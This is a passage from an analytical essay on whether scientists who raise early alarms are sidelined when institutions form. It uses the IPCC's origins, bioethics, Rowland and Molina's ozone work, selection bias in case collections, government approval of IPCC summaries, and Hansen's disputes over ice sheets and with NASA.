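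The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Department of Energy would get the official experts it wanted. Opponents of a treaty could "buy time", as Hecht and Tirpak put it, because nobody would expect a decision until the assessment was finished. The EPA and the State Department could accept the delay because governments would find it harder to dismiss a problem they had helped to assess, and a shared assessment had helped to build agreement on ozone.

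American officials also distrusted Tolba. He had offended some of their Latin American allies during the ozone talks, and both the United States and WMO reportedly wanted to stop him from controlling the climate issue in the same way. But WMO lacked the expertise to cover policy alone, so the Americans proposed that it sponsor the new body jointly with UNEP. ICSU dropped out, partly because it was more interested in research and partly because it was not intergovernmental.

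### The order of events

Agrawala shows that governments decided to create the IPCC before independent experts had begun to demand specific emissions cuts. Oppenheimer had implied the opposite order in 1989, when he wrote that the Bellagio report had provided a basis for the Toronto conference, which had then given impetus to the IPCC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | The Villach conference suggests a task force and a possible treaty |
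| July 1986 | UNEP, WMO and ICSU set up the AGGG |
| 1986 | US agencies debate Tolba's letter and settle on an intergovernmental assessment |
| June 1987 | WMO's Executive Council asks for an "intergovernmental mechanism" |
| September to November 1987 | The Villach and Bellagio workshops propose a limit of 0.1°C per decade |
| March 1988 | WMO asks governments whether they want to join the panel |
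| June 1988 | The Toronto conference calls for a 20 per cent cut |
| November 1988 | The IPCC holds its first session |

Skodvin's *Origin and Design* dates the council's resolution to May 1987, which doesn't change the argument. Governments were reacting to the 1985 conference and to Tolba's push for a treaty, not to targets, which nobody had yet proposed.

The later meetings may still have affected what happened to the AGGG. Officials were designing the panel throughout this period, and Franz reports that the 1987 policy recommendations were one reason some governments thought the experts had moved too far outside their control. Peter Usher, a UNEP official, told Franz that governments considered the AGGG too narrow and preferred a forum that included their own scientists.

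### Bolin moves to the new panel

The IPCC first met in Geneva in November 1988 and elected Bolin chairman. Hecht and Tirpak say governments agreed on him quickly because people respected both his science and his objectivity about policy. He was still chairman when Agrawala interviewed him in 1997.

Bolin believed in the new design. Soon after governments asked him to lead the panel, he told the climatologist Stephen Schneider that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended the panel's first session, but 98 attended the 1995 session that completed the second assessment.

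Tolba kept some influence too. In his opening speech he told the delegates to form three working groups, on the science, the impacts and the possible responses, and most of them supported him. But he then lost control of the treaty, which he had hoped a small task force of specialists would prepare quietly, as one had done for ozone. Brazil and Mexico distrusted this arrangement and saw climate change as an economic development issue as well as a technical one. They pressed the UN General Assembly to take over, the United States eventually supported them, and in 1990 the Assembly created a negotiating committee open to all governments. Poorer countries, like the reluctant United States, wanted to replace small groups of experts, in their case because they had hardly any experts in those groups.

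### "Death by starvation"

Agrawala's 1999 study of the AGGG described its first years as almost utopian, because a small network of experts, international organizations and campaigners had a near monopoly on the climate agenda and faced no attacks from industrial lobbies and little vetting by governments. Then the cost of acting on climate change became a political issue, and the sponsors lost interest, though nobody abolished the group. The climate history blog post *July 2, 1988* (All Our Yesterdays, 2026) quotes the passage. The group's third meeting ended in Toronto a few days after the big conference, and several members who had already been playing a marginal part dropped out.

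The group's remaining work appeared in four volumes in 1990, the same year as the IPCC's much more influential first report. That November, James Dooge, who had spoken for ICSU at Villach in 1985, asked WMO either to abolish the AGGG or to give it regular funding and a clear role. WMO did not reply. Dooge later said, "It was death by starvation" (Agrawala 1999, reprinted in All Our Yesterdays, *November 3, 1990*, 2023).

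Other members besides Bolin also fared better than the group. Hare gave the paper on the greenhouse effect at Toronto. Several observers credit Goodman with drafting the climate passages of *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a UN commission led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Those passages drew almost entirely on the Villach findings. The publisher reprinted the report six times in its first year, so Goodman probably reached more people through the commission than through the AGGG.

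### Capture or repair

One reading of these events is that reluctant governments took control of the issue. Skodvin thinks the United States probably wanted more control over any discussion of cutting emissions. An American official chaired the IPCC's working group on responses, and according to a study Skodvin cites, the United States used this position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent. Governments also approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which lets a few of them weaken the wording. This does not by itself show that the reports understate the danger.

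The other reading is that governments repaired a badly designed institution. Pearce and Mahony (2023) call the AGGG small, underfunded and arguably too distant from the policy process to be effective. Agrawala goes further, calling something like the IPCC "an evolutionary necessity". Both fit what Bolin, an AGGG member, said about the group.

The results suggest that the replacement was a repair, at least for the science. If some American agencies wanted the IPCC in order to delay a treaty, the plan failed. In its first report, in 1990, the panel warned that without a change of policy the world would probably warm faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Hecht and Tirpak write that the scientific report triggered the start of the treaty process, and in June 1992 representatives of 154 nations signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Jean Ripert, the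 French diplomat who first chaired the negotiations, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. In his experience, taking part in the panel had taught many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. Agrawala presents Ripert as having no stake in the panel, which overstates his independence a little, since he had chaired one of its committees.

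Capture better describes what happened to the targets. The convention's aim of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate resembles the idea behind the Bellagio limit, but the convention does not define how much warming is dangerous. The United States also refused any binding timetable for cutting emissions. Governments did not put a temperature limit into a climate treaty until the Paris Agreement of 2015. The experts of 1987 had lost the power to propose such a limit through an official body, and the IPCC has avoided recommending policies ever since.

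Governments may not always have to replace the experts who came first. They had very little involvement in the ozone assessments of the 1980s, yet a treaty followed. Agrawala answers that ozone-damaging chemicals mattered much less to national economies than energy does, and that some influential governments already wanted an ozone treaty. So governments can leave a small group of experts in charge when its advice is cheap to follow or when powerful countries already agree with it. They are more likely to want their own body when the advice is expensive to follow and disputed.

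### Whether the alarmists were sidelined

The people who raised the alarm at Villach wanted influence. Goodman raised money for workshops, and Dooge asked for the AGGG to have a proper role. But not all of them wanted a place on the new panel. Only one environmental advocacy group attended the IPCC's first session, because many others chose to attend a conference in Hamburg instead.

The refusals concerned institutions. The Department of Energy refused to accept the Villach report as a basis for a treaty, and WMO ignored Dooge's request. None of these histories describes a government vetoing a particular scientist for being too alarming.

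Scientists who were not alarmed did no better than the alarmists, and at least one group did worse. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko believed that warming would improve harvests and said that cutting emissions "would be a crime against humanity". Hecht and Tirpak report that the Soviet Union felt excluded from the IPCC's scientific working group, and that its delegates argued for including Budyko's scenarios. The panel's first chairman had helped to raise the alarm in 1985, but he was more cautious than the organizers of Bellagio. Governments may have cared more about that caution than about whether he had given a warning.

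The IPCC adopted almost all of the AGGG's concern about warming but left out its proposed limits. The AGGG lost its official standing, its hope of funding and its control of the agenda, but its best-known member got the most important post in the IPCC. The case therefore supports the idea that governments replace early groups, but offers little evidence that they exclude those groups' members.

### The United States leaves

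In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump directed the US government to withdraw from 66 international organizations he considered contrary to American interests. The list included the IPCC and the Framework Convention.

The announcement tests an institution that relies on the consent of governments. The AGGG had three sponsors and faded away when they lost interest. The IPCC has more than 190 other member governments, so it can continue without the United States, which did the most to design it. It also accepts author nominations from international and non-governmental organizations, so American scientists can still contribute.

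The harder problem is political, because if American officials no longer help to approve the IPCC's reports, a future administration can reject them on the same grounds that the Department of Energy used against Villach. American officials had asked for an intergovernmental panel partly because they would not accept findings that governments had no part in preparing. The United States still left after taking part for more than thirty-five years, so participation evidently makes consent easier to get but does not make it permanent.

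## Whether the pattern comes from choosing the memorable cases

Berg organized the conference that set the terms for regulating his field, and Bolin chaired the body that replaced his own advisory group. Neither man fits the story of an alarmist shut out by an institution. Drexler fits it much better, and people who tell the story often start with him. A sceptic would say that the pattern comes entirely from choosing cases like his, because an ignored alarmist makes a good magazine article, while a scientist who warns early and then joins the committee is remembered as a committee member rather than an alarmist.

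Serious researchers also choose cases for reasons unrelated to how typical they are. Muehlhauser, who paired nanotechnology with cryonics, picked his cases mostly because they resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI and because good histories of them were easy to find. Those criteria are sensible for a foundation looking for lessons about grant-making, but cases chosen that way can't be used to estimate how often early advocates lose out.

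### An invented example

Suppose 100 people raised early alarms in fields that later got institutions, and 40 gained a role while 60 did not. Suppose historians then write about 5 of the 40 and 30 of the 60.

| Invented figures | Gained a role | Did not | Share sidelined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All early alarmists | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Those with a written history | 5 | 30 | 86% |

Suppose a sidelined alarmist has a one-in-two chance of attracting a historian and any other early alarmist has a one-in-eight chance. If 86 per cent of the alarmists in 35 histories were sidelined, a reader who took that as the overall rate would overestimate it, even if every history were accurate. With that fourfold difference, most alarmists in the histories would be sidelined even if only 21 per cent of all early alarmists were. Nobody knows how strongly historians actually prefer the sidelined, so nobody can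 work back from the published cases to the true share.

Even the true figure of 60 per cent of alarmists sidelined would not show that warnings harm careers. If equally eminent scientists who raised no alarm also gained a role 40 per cent of the time, raising the alarm made no difference on average. Speaking out would look harmful if 70 per cent of the quiet scientists had gained a role, and helpful if only 20 per cent had. Studying more alarmists would not settle the question, because the missing information is about the scientists who said nothing.

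The example also leaves out fields that never developed an institution. Some alarmists in those fields may have been wrong. Others may have failed so completely that nobody built one, which is arguably worse than losing a place in it.

The NanoBusiness Alliance's request that Senate staff drop the study of molecular manufacturing is documented, whatever happened to alarmists in other fields. But a sceptic can fairly deny that anyone could predict the next alarmist's fate from that episode.

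### Bioethics and the vacuum

The theologians and philosophers who founded bioethics gained seats, money and control of the agenda. According to Muehlhauser, they tended to be more wary of new medical techniques than doctors were, and their rise annoyed many doctors, who thought medical expertise was necessary, and perhaps sufficient, to judge such questions. When government commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, the theologians and philosophers had already done enough work to count as the experts. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, was the main author of the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out principles for research on human subjects.

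The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, attributes this to a "vacuum of moral authority". From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association published ethical principles but left each doctor to interpret them. Baker compares this to Prohibition, when the American ban on alcohol left a gap that cola companies filled. Scandals and new techniques eventually forced officials to make rules, and the association was in no position to negotiate them. Officials and foundations turned instead to what Baker calls a "hodgepodge" of former theologians, lawyers, philosophers and others.

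The gap filled quickly in hospitals. The association opposed the idea of hospital ethics committees, and a 1983 survey found them in only 4.3 per cent of larger hospitals. A presidential commission then published a model law for establishing them, and by 1985, 60 per cent of hospitals had one. There was a similar gap in teaching, because doctors had written no textbooks for ethics courses that nobody required. When medical schools began to require these courses, teachers used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Beauchamp and James Childress.

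Baker's best evidence is a comparison with Europe, where the same medical innovations arrived but doctors' organizations had kept their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service covertly limited dialysis to younger patients, and bioethicists there did not protest. Baker both proposed the explanation and chose the two countries, so the comparison can't settle the matter. Still, it suggests why the bioethicists did better than Drexler. They took over a role that American doctors had left vacant, while he was competing with chemists and materials scientists who wanted both the name "nanotechnology" and the budget.

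Bioethicists also needed little funding. Muehlhauser estimates that foundations and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s, some of it on the Hastings Center, its first major institute. He suspects that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without this money, though he is unsure. Even allowing for inflation, it was far less than the $464 million that the NNI's agencies spent in the initiative's first year. Because outside funders supported them, bioethicists did not have to win a large budget from an established discipline.

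However, bioethicists succeeded as a group, and Muehlhauser's history does not cover what happened to the first individuals to speak up. Some of them may have lost out to colleagues who arrived later.

### Rowland and Molina

The history of ozone depletion does center on individuals, whom a rich industry tried to discredit. In 1973 F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, a postdoctoral researcher, asked what became of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks off a chlorine atom. Rowland and Molina calculated that each chlorine atom could destroy 100,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

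Their paper appeared in *Nature* in June 1974 and attracted little attention, so Rowland began approaching politicians and the press. In September 1975 he was the first witness at Senate hearings on the ozone layer, according to UC Irvine Libraries' *Discovery of a Lifetime* (2011), the catalogue of an exhibition about him.

The industry responded quickly. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, a tribute from the environmental campaign group EIA, describes a full-page advertisement from 1975 in which the chemical company DuPont warned against letting a valuable industry be "hypothesized out of existence". A senior DuPont official called the science "pure science fiction", a label that nanotechnology's promoters later used against Drexler. An article in the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* implied that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents.

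Other scientists were cold too. Rowland described himself and Molina as "real interlopers" in atmospheric science, and many academics thought that a professor should stay out of politics. According to an *OC Metro* profile republished by UCI News, his invitations to lecture at other universities, once plentiful, became rare for more than a decade. The profile is admiring, but Rowland's colleague Ralph Cicerone, who had worked on the same problem, confirms the hostility. He said that a scientist who went public as Rowland had "damn well better be right" or face permanent discredit.

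A committee of the National Academy of Sciences confirmed in 1976 that Rowland was right about the danger of CFCs. He joked that the warning now came from "a couple of crackpots and the National Academy of Science". Progress stalled in the early 1980s. In 1985, British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production.

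By 1988 Rowland was helping to assess the evidence as a member of the international Ozone Trends Panel. Its chair, Robert Watson, lists Cicerone as a member too. Rowland later became president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and from 1994 to 2002 he was foreign secretary of the National Academy of Sciences. He and Molina shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen. Cicerone became president of the Academy.

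In 1984, Rowland would have been an excellent example of a sidelined alarmist, after corporate smears and a decade of professional coldness, but by 1994 he would have been an example of the opposite. Any count of sidelined alarmists therefore depends on its date. An alarmist whose warning is still disputed may recover as Rowland did or may stay sidelined for good.

Rowland also had advantages that few early alarmists share. He had founded his university's chemistry department and was a full professor with more than 75 publications by age 36. Measurements could also confirm his prediction within his working life. His case shows that an industry's hostility does not always sideline an alarmist, but it is weak evidence about those who lack his standing or who warn of dangers that never become visible.

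### Collections of ignored warnings

Larger collections of cases can be selective too. For the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency asked experts on particular hazards to date the early warnings and describe how people had used or neglected them. All 14 case studies were "false negatives", in which someone gave a warning and nobody took preventive action. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

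For the second volume, published in 2013, the European Environment Agency took advice on topics from its editors, an advisory board and outside scientists. Some of these advisers belonged to the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental and occupational health co-founded by Irving Selikoff. The volume names Selikoff, who had warned about asbestos, as one of the scientists who suffered for their warnings. Such advisers know the subject well, but they would naturally think first of warnings that the authorities should have heeded.

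Carl Cranor's chapter on protecting early warners, in the European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation*, includes a panel by David Gee that lists ten scientists who faced harassment, from John Snow on cholera to Stephen Schneider on climate change. Gee also mentions others who wished to remain anonymous. He counts personal attacks, lost funding, missed promotions and removal from scientific work as harassment, so the term overlaps with sidelining. The chapter has no matching list of early warners whose colleagues treated them decently. Gee observes that people seem readier to recognize harassment once later science has vindicated the warning, so scientists who received the same treatment but turned out to be wrong are likely to be missing from the list. The list proves that people who give sound warnings are sometimes harassed, but not that they usually are.

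Critics of precaution have made lists of the opposite kind, of scares they consider groundless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, gathered 88 such cases from the literature and from interviews, and checked them against later scientific reviews. They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a regulator had acted on the alarm and scientists later had at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, summarized the results for the 2013 volume:

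- About a third of the cases were real risks.
- In about another third, the evidence was still too uncertain or disputed to decide.
- Four were false positives: the expected return of a corn disease in 1971, swine flu in the United States in 1976, the artificial sweetener saccharin, and the effect of irradiated food on consumers' health.
- In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only one of several risks, or the remedy would have created a risk of its own.

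Four false alarms out of 88 is strikingly few, since people who wanted to find false alarms had compiled most of the examples. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria were too generous to the alarmists. He objected, for example, that the study treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified, and that it treated statistical associations as known causes. If he is right, some of the risks the study classed as real belong with the undecided ones, and it may have missed false positives.

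The definition also excludes many false alarms. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but the scare did not count as a false positive because no regulator had restricted the vaccine. The 88 cases therefore don't measure how often alarmists are mistaken, but they are a reason not to assume that a warning was baseless just because critics called it so.

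Hansen and his colleagues classified alarms and did not follow the careers of the people who raised them. In one of their cases, though, the usual roles were reversed, with an alarmed official controlling the agenda and a less alarmed expert losing the argument. In 1976 David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control, wanted to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu. A member of his advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. The government vaccinated 40 million people, and the epidemic never came.

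### Cassandras by definition

Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who had both worked on the US National Security Council, took a more popular approach in *Warnings* (2017). Shelf Awareness counts seven case studies in the book of accurate predictions that went unheeded, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The book calls such forecasters Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. Big Think describes them as experts who "are dismissed by other experts", so all Cassandras are ignored by definition.

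Few of the memorable cases involve early alarmists. Harry Markopolos took his evidence against Madoff to the Securities and Exchange Commission six times, but the commission had existed for decades by then, so he was not an early alarmist.

Clarke and Eddy used their cases to devise a "Cassandra coefficient". It has 24 factors, such as whether the disaster has ever happened before and whether the forecaster has an off-putting personality, which analysts weigh by their own judgement (Garber, 2017, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*). Clarke told Big Think that the method could begin to show "who's right and who's Chicken Little". To test this, he and Eddy would also have needed many cases in which confident experts with plenty of data predicted disasters that never happened.

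Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) makes this objection from experience. Thousands of competent people warn that some company is in trouble, and the reviewer, a professional investor, sees too little difference between the warnings that come true and those that don't. The reviewer also applied the coefficient to the warnings about Madoff and concluded that it would have given them fairly low priority. The book only briefly mentions failed predictions, such as the famines that some writers expected from the 1970s onwards.

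Its most useful evidence may be in the Fukushima chapter, which allows a comparison between heeded and ignored warnings about the same danger. Many people apparently warned that Japan's tsunami defences were too weak, and at least one of them persuaded the authorities to protect a different nuclear site adequately. The reviewer was disappointed to find no explanation for why that person succeeded, except that they seemed more confident or perhaps louder.

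Clarke also suggests that experts become more strident after people ignore them, which puts listeners off further. Seven cases chosen for their outcome can suggest this idea but can't test it.

### The data that would test the claim

A fair test would start with a list of technologies chosen without regard to what happened to the people who warned about them. The list might include every technology for which the US government created a dedicated programme or regulator between 1945 and 2000, along with similar technologies that never got one. Researchers would then search newspapers, journals and hearings for public warnings made before each programme or regulator existed. They could not rely on later histories to find the alarmists, because the suspected bias comes from historians' choice of cases.

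Researchers would need to match each alarmist with a colleague in the same field who had kept quiet and who had a similar age, post and publication record at the date of the warning. Matching on later fame would spoil the comparison, since a warning can make or ruin a reputation. For both people, researchers would record seats, grants, and whether each had sought a role and been refused. They would also record whether the institution took up the alarmist's concern and whether the danger proved real.

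Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment did something similar for whole fields, recording year by year whether each of 29 factors was present in ten fields that aim to develop a technology, including quantum computing and fusion power. Eight had become self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. The other two, Drexler's and a programme to reverse ageing, had both met resistance from mainstream scientists and lacked prototypes. But Snodin warns that he and Kinniment found failed fields hard to identify, and probably knew of these two through communities drawn to ambitious ideas. One person also judged both the factors and the outcome for each field, and so may have unconsciously made them agree. A study of alarmists should give those two jobs to different people. It should also follow careers for at least twenty years, since a shorter study could easily end when a career stood where Rowland's did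 in 1984.

The number of people needed is a bigger obstacle. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 40 per cent chance of gaining a role from a 60 per cent chance would take about 95 alarmists and 95 matches, and distinguishing 40 per cent from 50 would take nearly 400 of each. Even these figures are too low, because what happens to a technology affects everyone who warned about it, so their cases aren't fully independent.

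Even with good matching, the quiet group could do better without anyone being punished for a warning, because scientists who badly want a committee seat may keep quiet for that reason. Cranor's chapter also cites some evidence that fear of harassment discourages young scientists from entering controversial fields. A dataset built from public warnings would miss those who stay away.

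## Whether institutions without their alarmists understate the danger

Excluding the people who first warned of a danger hurts them, but it does the public little harm unless the institution then understates the danger. The IPCC, the RAC and the NNI have existed long enough for us to compare what each predicted or permitted with what happened next, and their records don't show a common bias. The IPCC has been about right on temperature but slow to describe the worst that ice sheets might do. The RAC relaxed its rules, and no known epidemic followed. The NNI funded research on one hazard and neglected another, which has not yet appeared.

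### How governments approve an IPCC summary

The IPCC's members are governments, so critics often blame politicians for any weakness in its warnings. Scientists write the panel's long reports and draft a short Summary for Policymakers for each. Under IPCC (2024) guidance, governments approve the summary line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. They accept the underlying chapters as a whole, without discussing the wording. After that, the scientists may make only small corrections and changes that keep the chapters consistent with the summary. A government can therefore contest a finding in the summary but can't rewrite the chapter behind it.

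De Pryck observed the panel's sessions and describes the process in *Governmental Approval* (2022). Governments first send written comments on a draft. Delegates then meet the authors, usually for a week, to go through every sentence. If a few delegations object to a sentence, the chair sends them to the back of the room to settle it with the authors in a "huddle". If many object, they move to a separate meeting chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that also fails, the panel can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

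The authors have some power, because the panel would face severe criticism if governments changed a statement without the authors' consent. In 2014 delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. But authors also know in advance which statements governments will resist. De Pryck notes that this can lead them to censor themselves, and comparing drafts cannot measure that self-censorship.

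Comparing drafts is still useful. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares drafts of the eight summaries from the panel's fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. In the one the researchers studied most closely, the summary's own authors made 598 of the 886 revisions before the session with governments began, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. Christopher Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group that produced this summary, so the study is partly an insider's defence of the process.

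Even so, it documents some large cuts. The 2014 summary on reducing emissions lost three figures and ten panels that showed emissions by region or by countries' income. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. These passages could have embarrassed particular countries in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers.

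Governments have been less successful at removing the science itself. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the total carbon dioxide people have ever released, according to *Changing climate change*, a history of the idea. The topic was reportedly the last part of that summary to be approved, yet Mach and colleagues found that the passage about it grew from 145 words to 275. At the 2023 session, Saudi Arabia asked the panel to delete "adverse" from a phrase about the observed effects of climate change, but the word stayed, Quartz reports. Saudi delegates successfully opposed a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

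On this evidence, governments weaken statements about who is responsible more than they weaken estimates of how bad things will get. They can also delay a subject altogether. *Delays and Disagreements*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that in 2025 they put off deciding whether to hold an expert meeting about tipping points and high-impact events. But the best-known complaint that the IPCC understated a danger is about a number that scientists chose.

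### Reticence about the ice sheets

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen argued that his colleagues were more worried about the ice sheets than they admitted in public. In a court case over car emissions, a lawyer for the manufacturers had asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't think of one, although several had expressed deep concern to him privately.

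Hansen suspected that scientists had learned from what happened to John Mercer, who warned in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. People treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, although it wasn't clear who was right. Hansen believed that cautious scientists also got grants more easily. In his own case, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a paper on carbon dioxide in 1981, and it criticized the paper at a workshop.

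His main target was the sea-level range in the IPCC's 2007 report, 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The IPCC had left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because its scientists could not model it. It said so in the report, but the press and public took the range as a full forecast, and some newspapers announced that the expected rise had fallen.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues turned Hansen's complaint into a general hypothesis, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists fear overstating a danger more than understating it, and so lean toward low estimates. They attribute this to a profession that prizes restraint and to outsiders who punish false alarms more than missed dangers.

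They illustrate this with a warning about ozone. In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they announced that a hole could open there that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, a government scientist implied that it was "Chicken Little" research, and a NASA spokesman promised no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". The Arctic later suffered a severe loss of ozone in the unusually cold winter of 2010–11.

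The ice-sheet decision is harder to judge. Brysse and colleagues list four options that the IPCC's authors had in 2007:

- use the existing ice-sheet models and add strong warnings about their limits
- publish several rough estimates made by simpler methods
- describe their range as a probable lower bound
- assume that ice would go on flowing at about its recent rate, and make no forecast of any change

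They chose the last option. Several told interviewers that it was the best judgement possible at the time, and one of them, the glaciologist Richard Alley, said they had dug their heels in because they didn't know enough to give an answer. Refusing to guess was defensible, but printing a precise range that omitted the most worrying process was not, because they could have called it a lower bound without inventing any numbers.

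The absence of alarmists can't fully explain this caution. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* claims that the IPCC excludes outspoken scientists, but Michael Oppenheimer, who helped organize the 1987 Bellagio workshop, became a leading IPCC author. He also co-wrote the paper on least drama, which suggests that the tendency may be stronger in groups than in individuals, since a committee that needs agreement can most easily agree on whatever is least startling. If so, adding a few more worried scientists to the committee would not have changed much.

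### How the projections turned out

Reluctance to alarm people would matter little if climate projections were accurate, and for temperature they mostly were. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations, four were too warm and three were too cool.

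A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate or because emissions differ from those assumed. To separate these causes, the researchers calculated how much warming each model gave for a given increase in trapped heat, and compared that ratio with the observed one. By this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, and the researchers found no systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate warming.

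Hansen's own projections were among the 17. The middle scenario in his 1988 paper, which he called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent, largely because he expected too much methane and too many CFCs and similar gases. One scenario in his 1981 paper came closer to the observed temperatures than any other projection in the study, though this was partly luck, since its assumptions about greenhouse gases were off. By his account, he lost his Department of Energy grant because of the 1981 paper.

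The record on sea level is more mixed.

| IPCC report | Projected rise | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Almost 8 cm over 30 years | 9 cm |
| 2001 | Under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year, 1993–2006 |
| 2013 | Range for 2007–2018 | Highly consistent with the projection |

The 2001 figures come from a comparison over a short period, which Brysse and colleagues used as evidence for their hypothesis. Later tests found the panel's projections more accurate. Slangen et al. (2022) made the comparison for the 2013 report. The 1996 result comes from Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, which also reports that the panel had underestimated melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre short, the panel must have overestimated something else, which hid the error that Hansen complained about.

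Hansen's alternative has not done well so far either. He supposed that ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, reaching a total of about 5 metres by the end of the century. His starting figure was good. The ice sheets added about 12 millimetres between 2006 and 2018, about four times the rate of the 1990s, according to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025). But at his doubling rate, they would have to add 4 centimetres between 2025 and 2035, about as fast as the sea is now rising from all causes. Hansen said he could not prove the doubling time and offered it as an illustration.

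The slower danger he described remains serious. During a warm period that began about 129,000 years ago, global temperatures were only 0.5 to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, but the sea was probably several metres higher than today. Nobody knows how quickly shrinking ice sheets could raise the sea that much under present conditions.

In its sixth assessment, in 2021, the IPCC added a separate curve for unlikely but disastrous ice loss and said it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. According to Clase, the IPCC used "storylines", accounts of plausible futures, and drew one version of the curve for scientists and a simpler one for everybody else. These changes met much of the objection Hansen had made fourteen years earlier. Several past and present IPCC authors had warned in December 2020 that the panel's terminology could hide the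 worst cases, according to the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Sea-level Rise by 2100 Could Exceed IPCC Projections Under High Emissions Scenarios*. In April 2026 the same organization summarized a study advising that governments may need to plan for at least 1 metre of sea-level rise this century. The organization campaigns on the loss of ice, so it has reason to pick out the more worrying research.

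"Reticence is fine for IPCC", Hansen wrote, because caution made its conclusions widely acceptable. But he also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to publish a separate, plainly written report on the ice sheets. An institution that needs everyone's agreement can produce good central estimates, but a smaller group is better placed to describe unlikely disasters.

### Hansen and NASA

In December 2005 Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, gave a lecture calling for prompt cuts in emissions. The following month he told *The New York Times* that, after the lecture, officials at NASA headquarters had ordered the agency's press staff to review his coming lectures, papers, website postings and interview requests. One press officer, a young political appointee named George Deutsch, had turned down a request from National Public Radio to interview Hansen. A senior NASA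 spokesman denied any attempt to silence Hansen and said the rules applied to everyone.

The restrictions did not last. Deutsch resigned in February 2006, after it emerged that he had not finished the university degree on his résumé, and NASA adopted a more open policy on contact with the press. In 2008 the agency's inspector general concluded that the headquarters press office had reduced, marginalized or mischaracterized the climate science it released to the public. Hansen kept his post and his research throughout, and ran the institute until he retired in 2013. Officials had tried to control his access to the public without removing him, and their attempt made him better known.

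Hansen has since argued again that the IPCC is too cautious. *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by about 4.8°C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. It also argued that warming had sped up since 2010, from 0.18°C per decade to at least 0.27°C, and would pass 2°C before 2050. It attributed the acceleration largely to cleaner air. Sulphur pollution cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, so removing it exposes warming that it had offset. A 2025 paper by Hansen's group emphasized the role of a 2020 international rule that cut the sulphur in ships' fuel.

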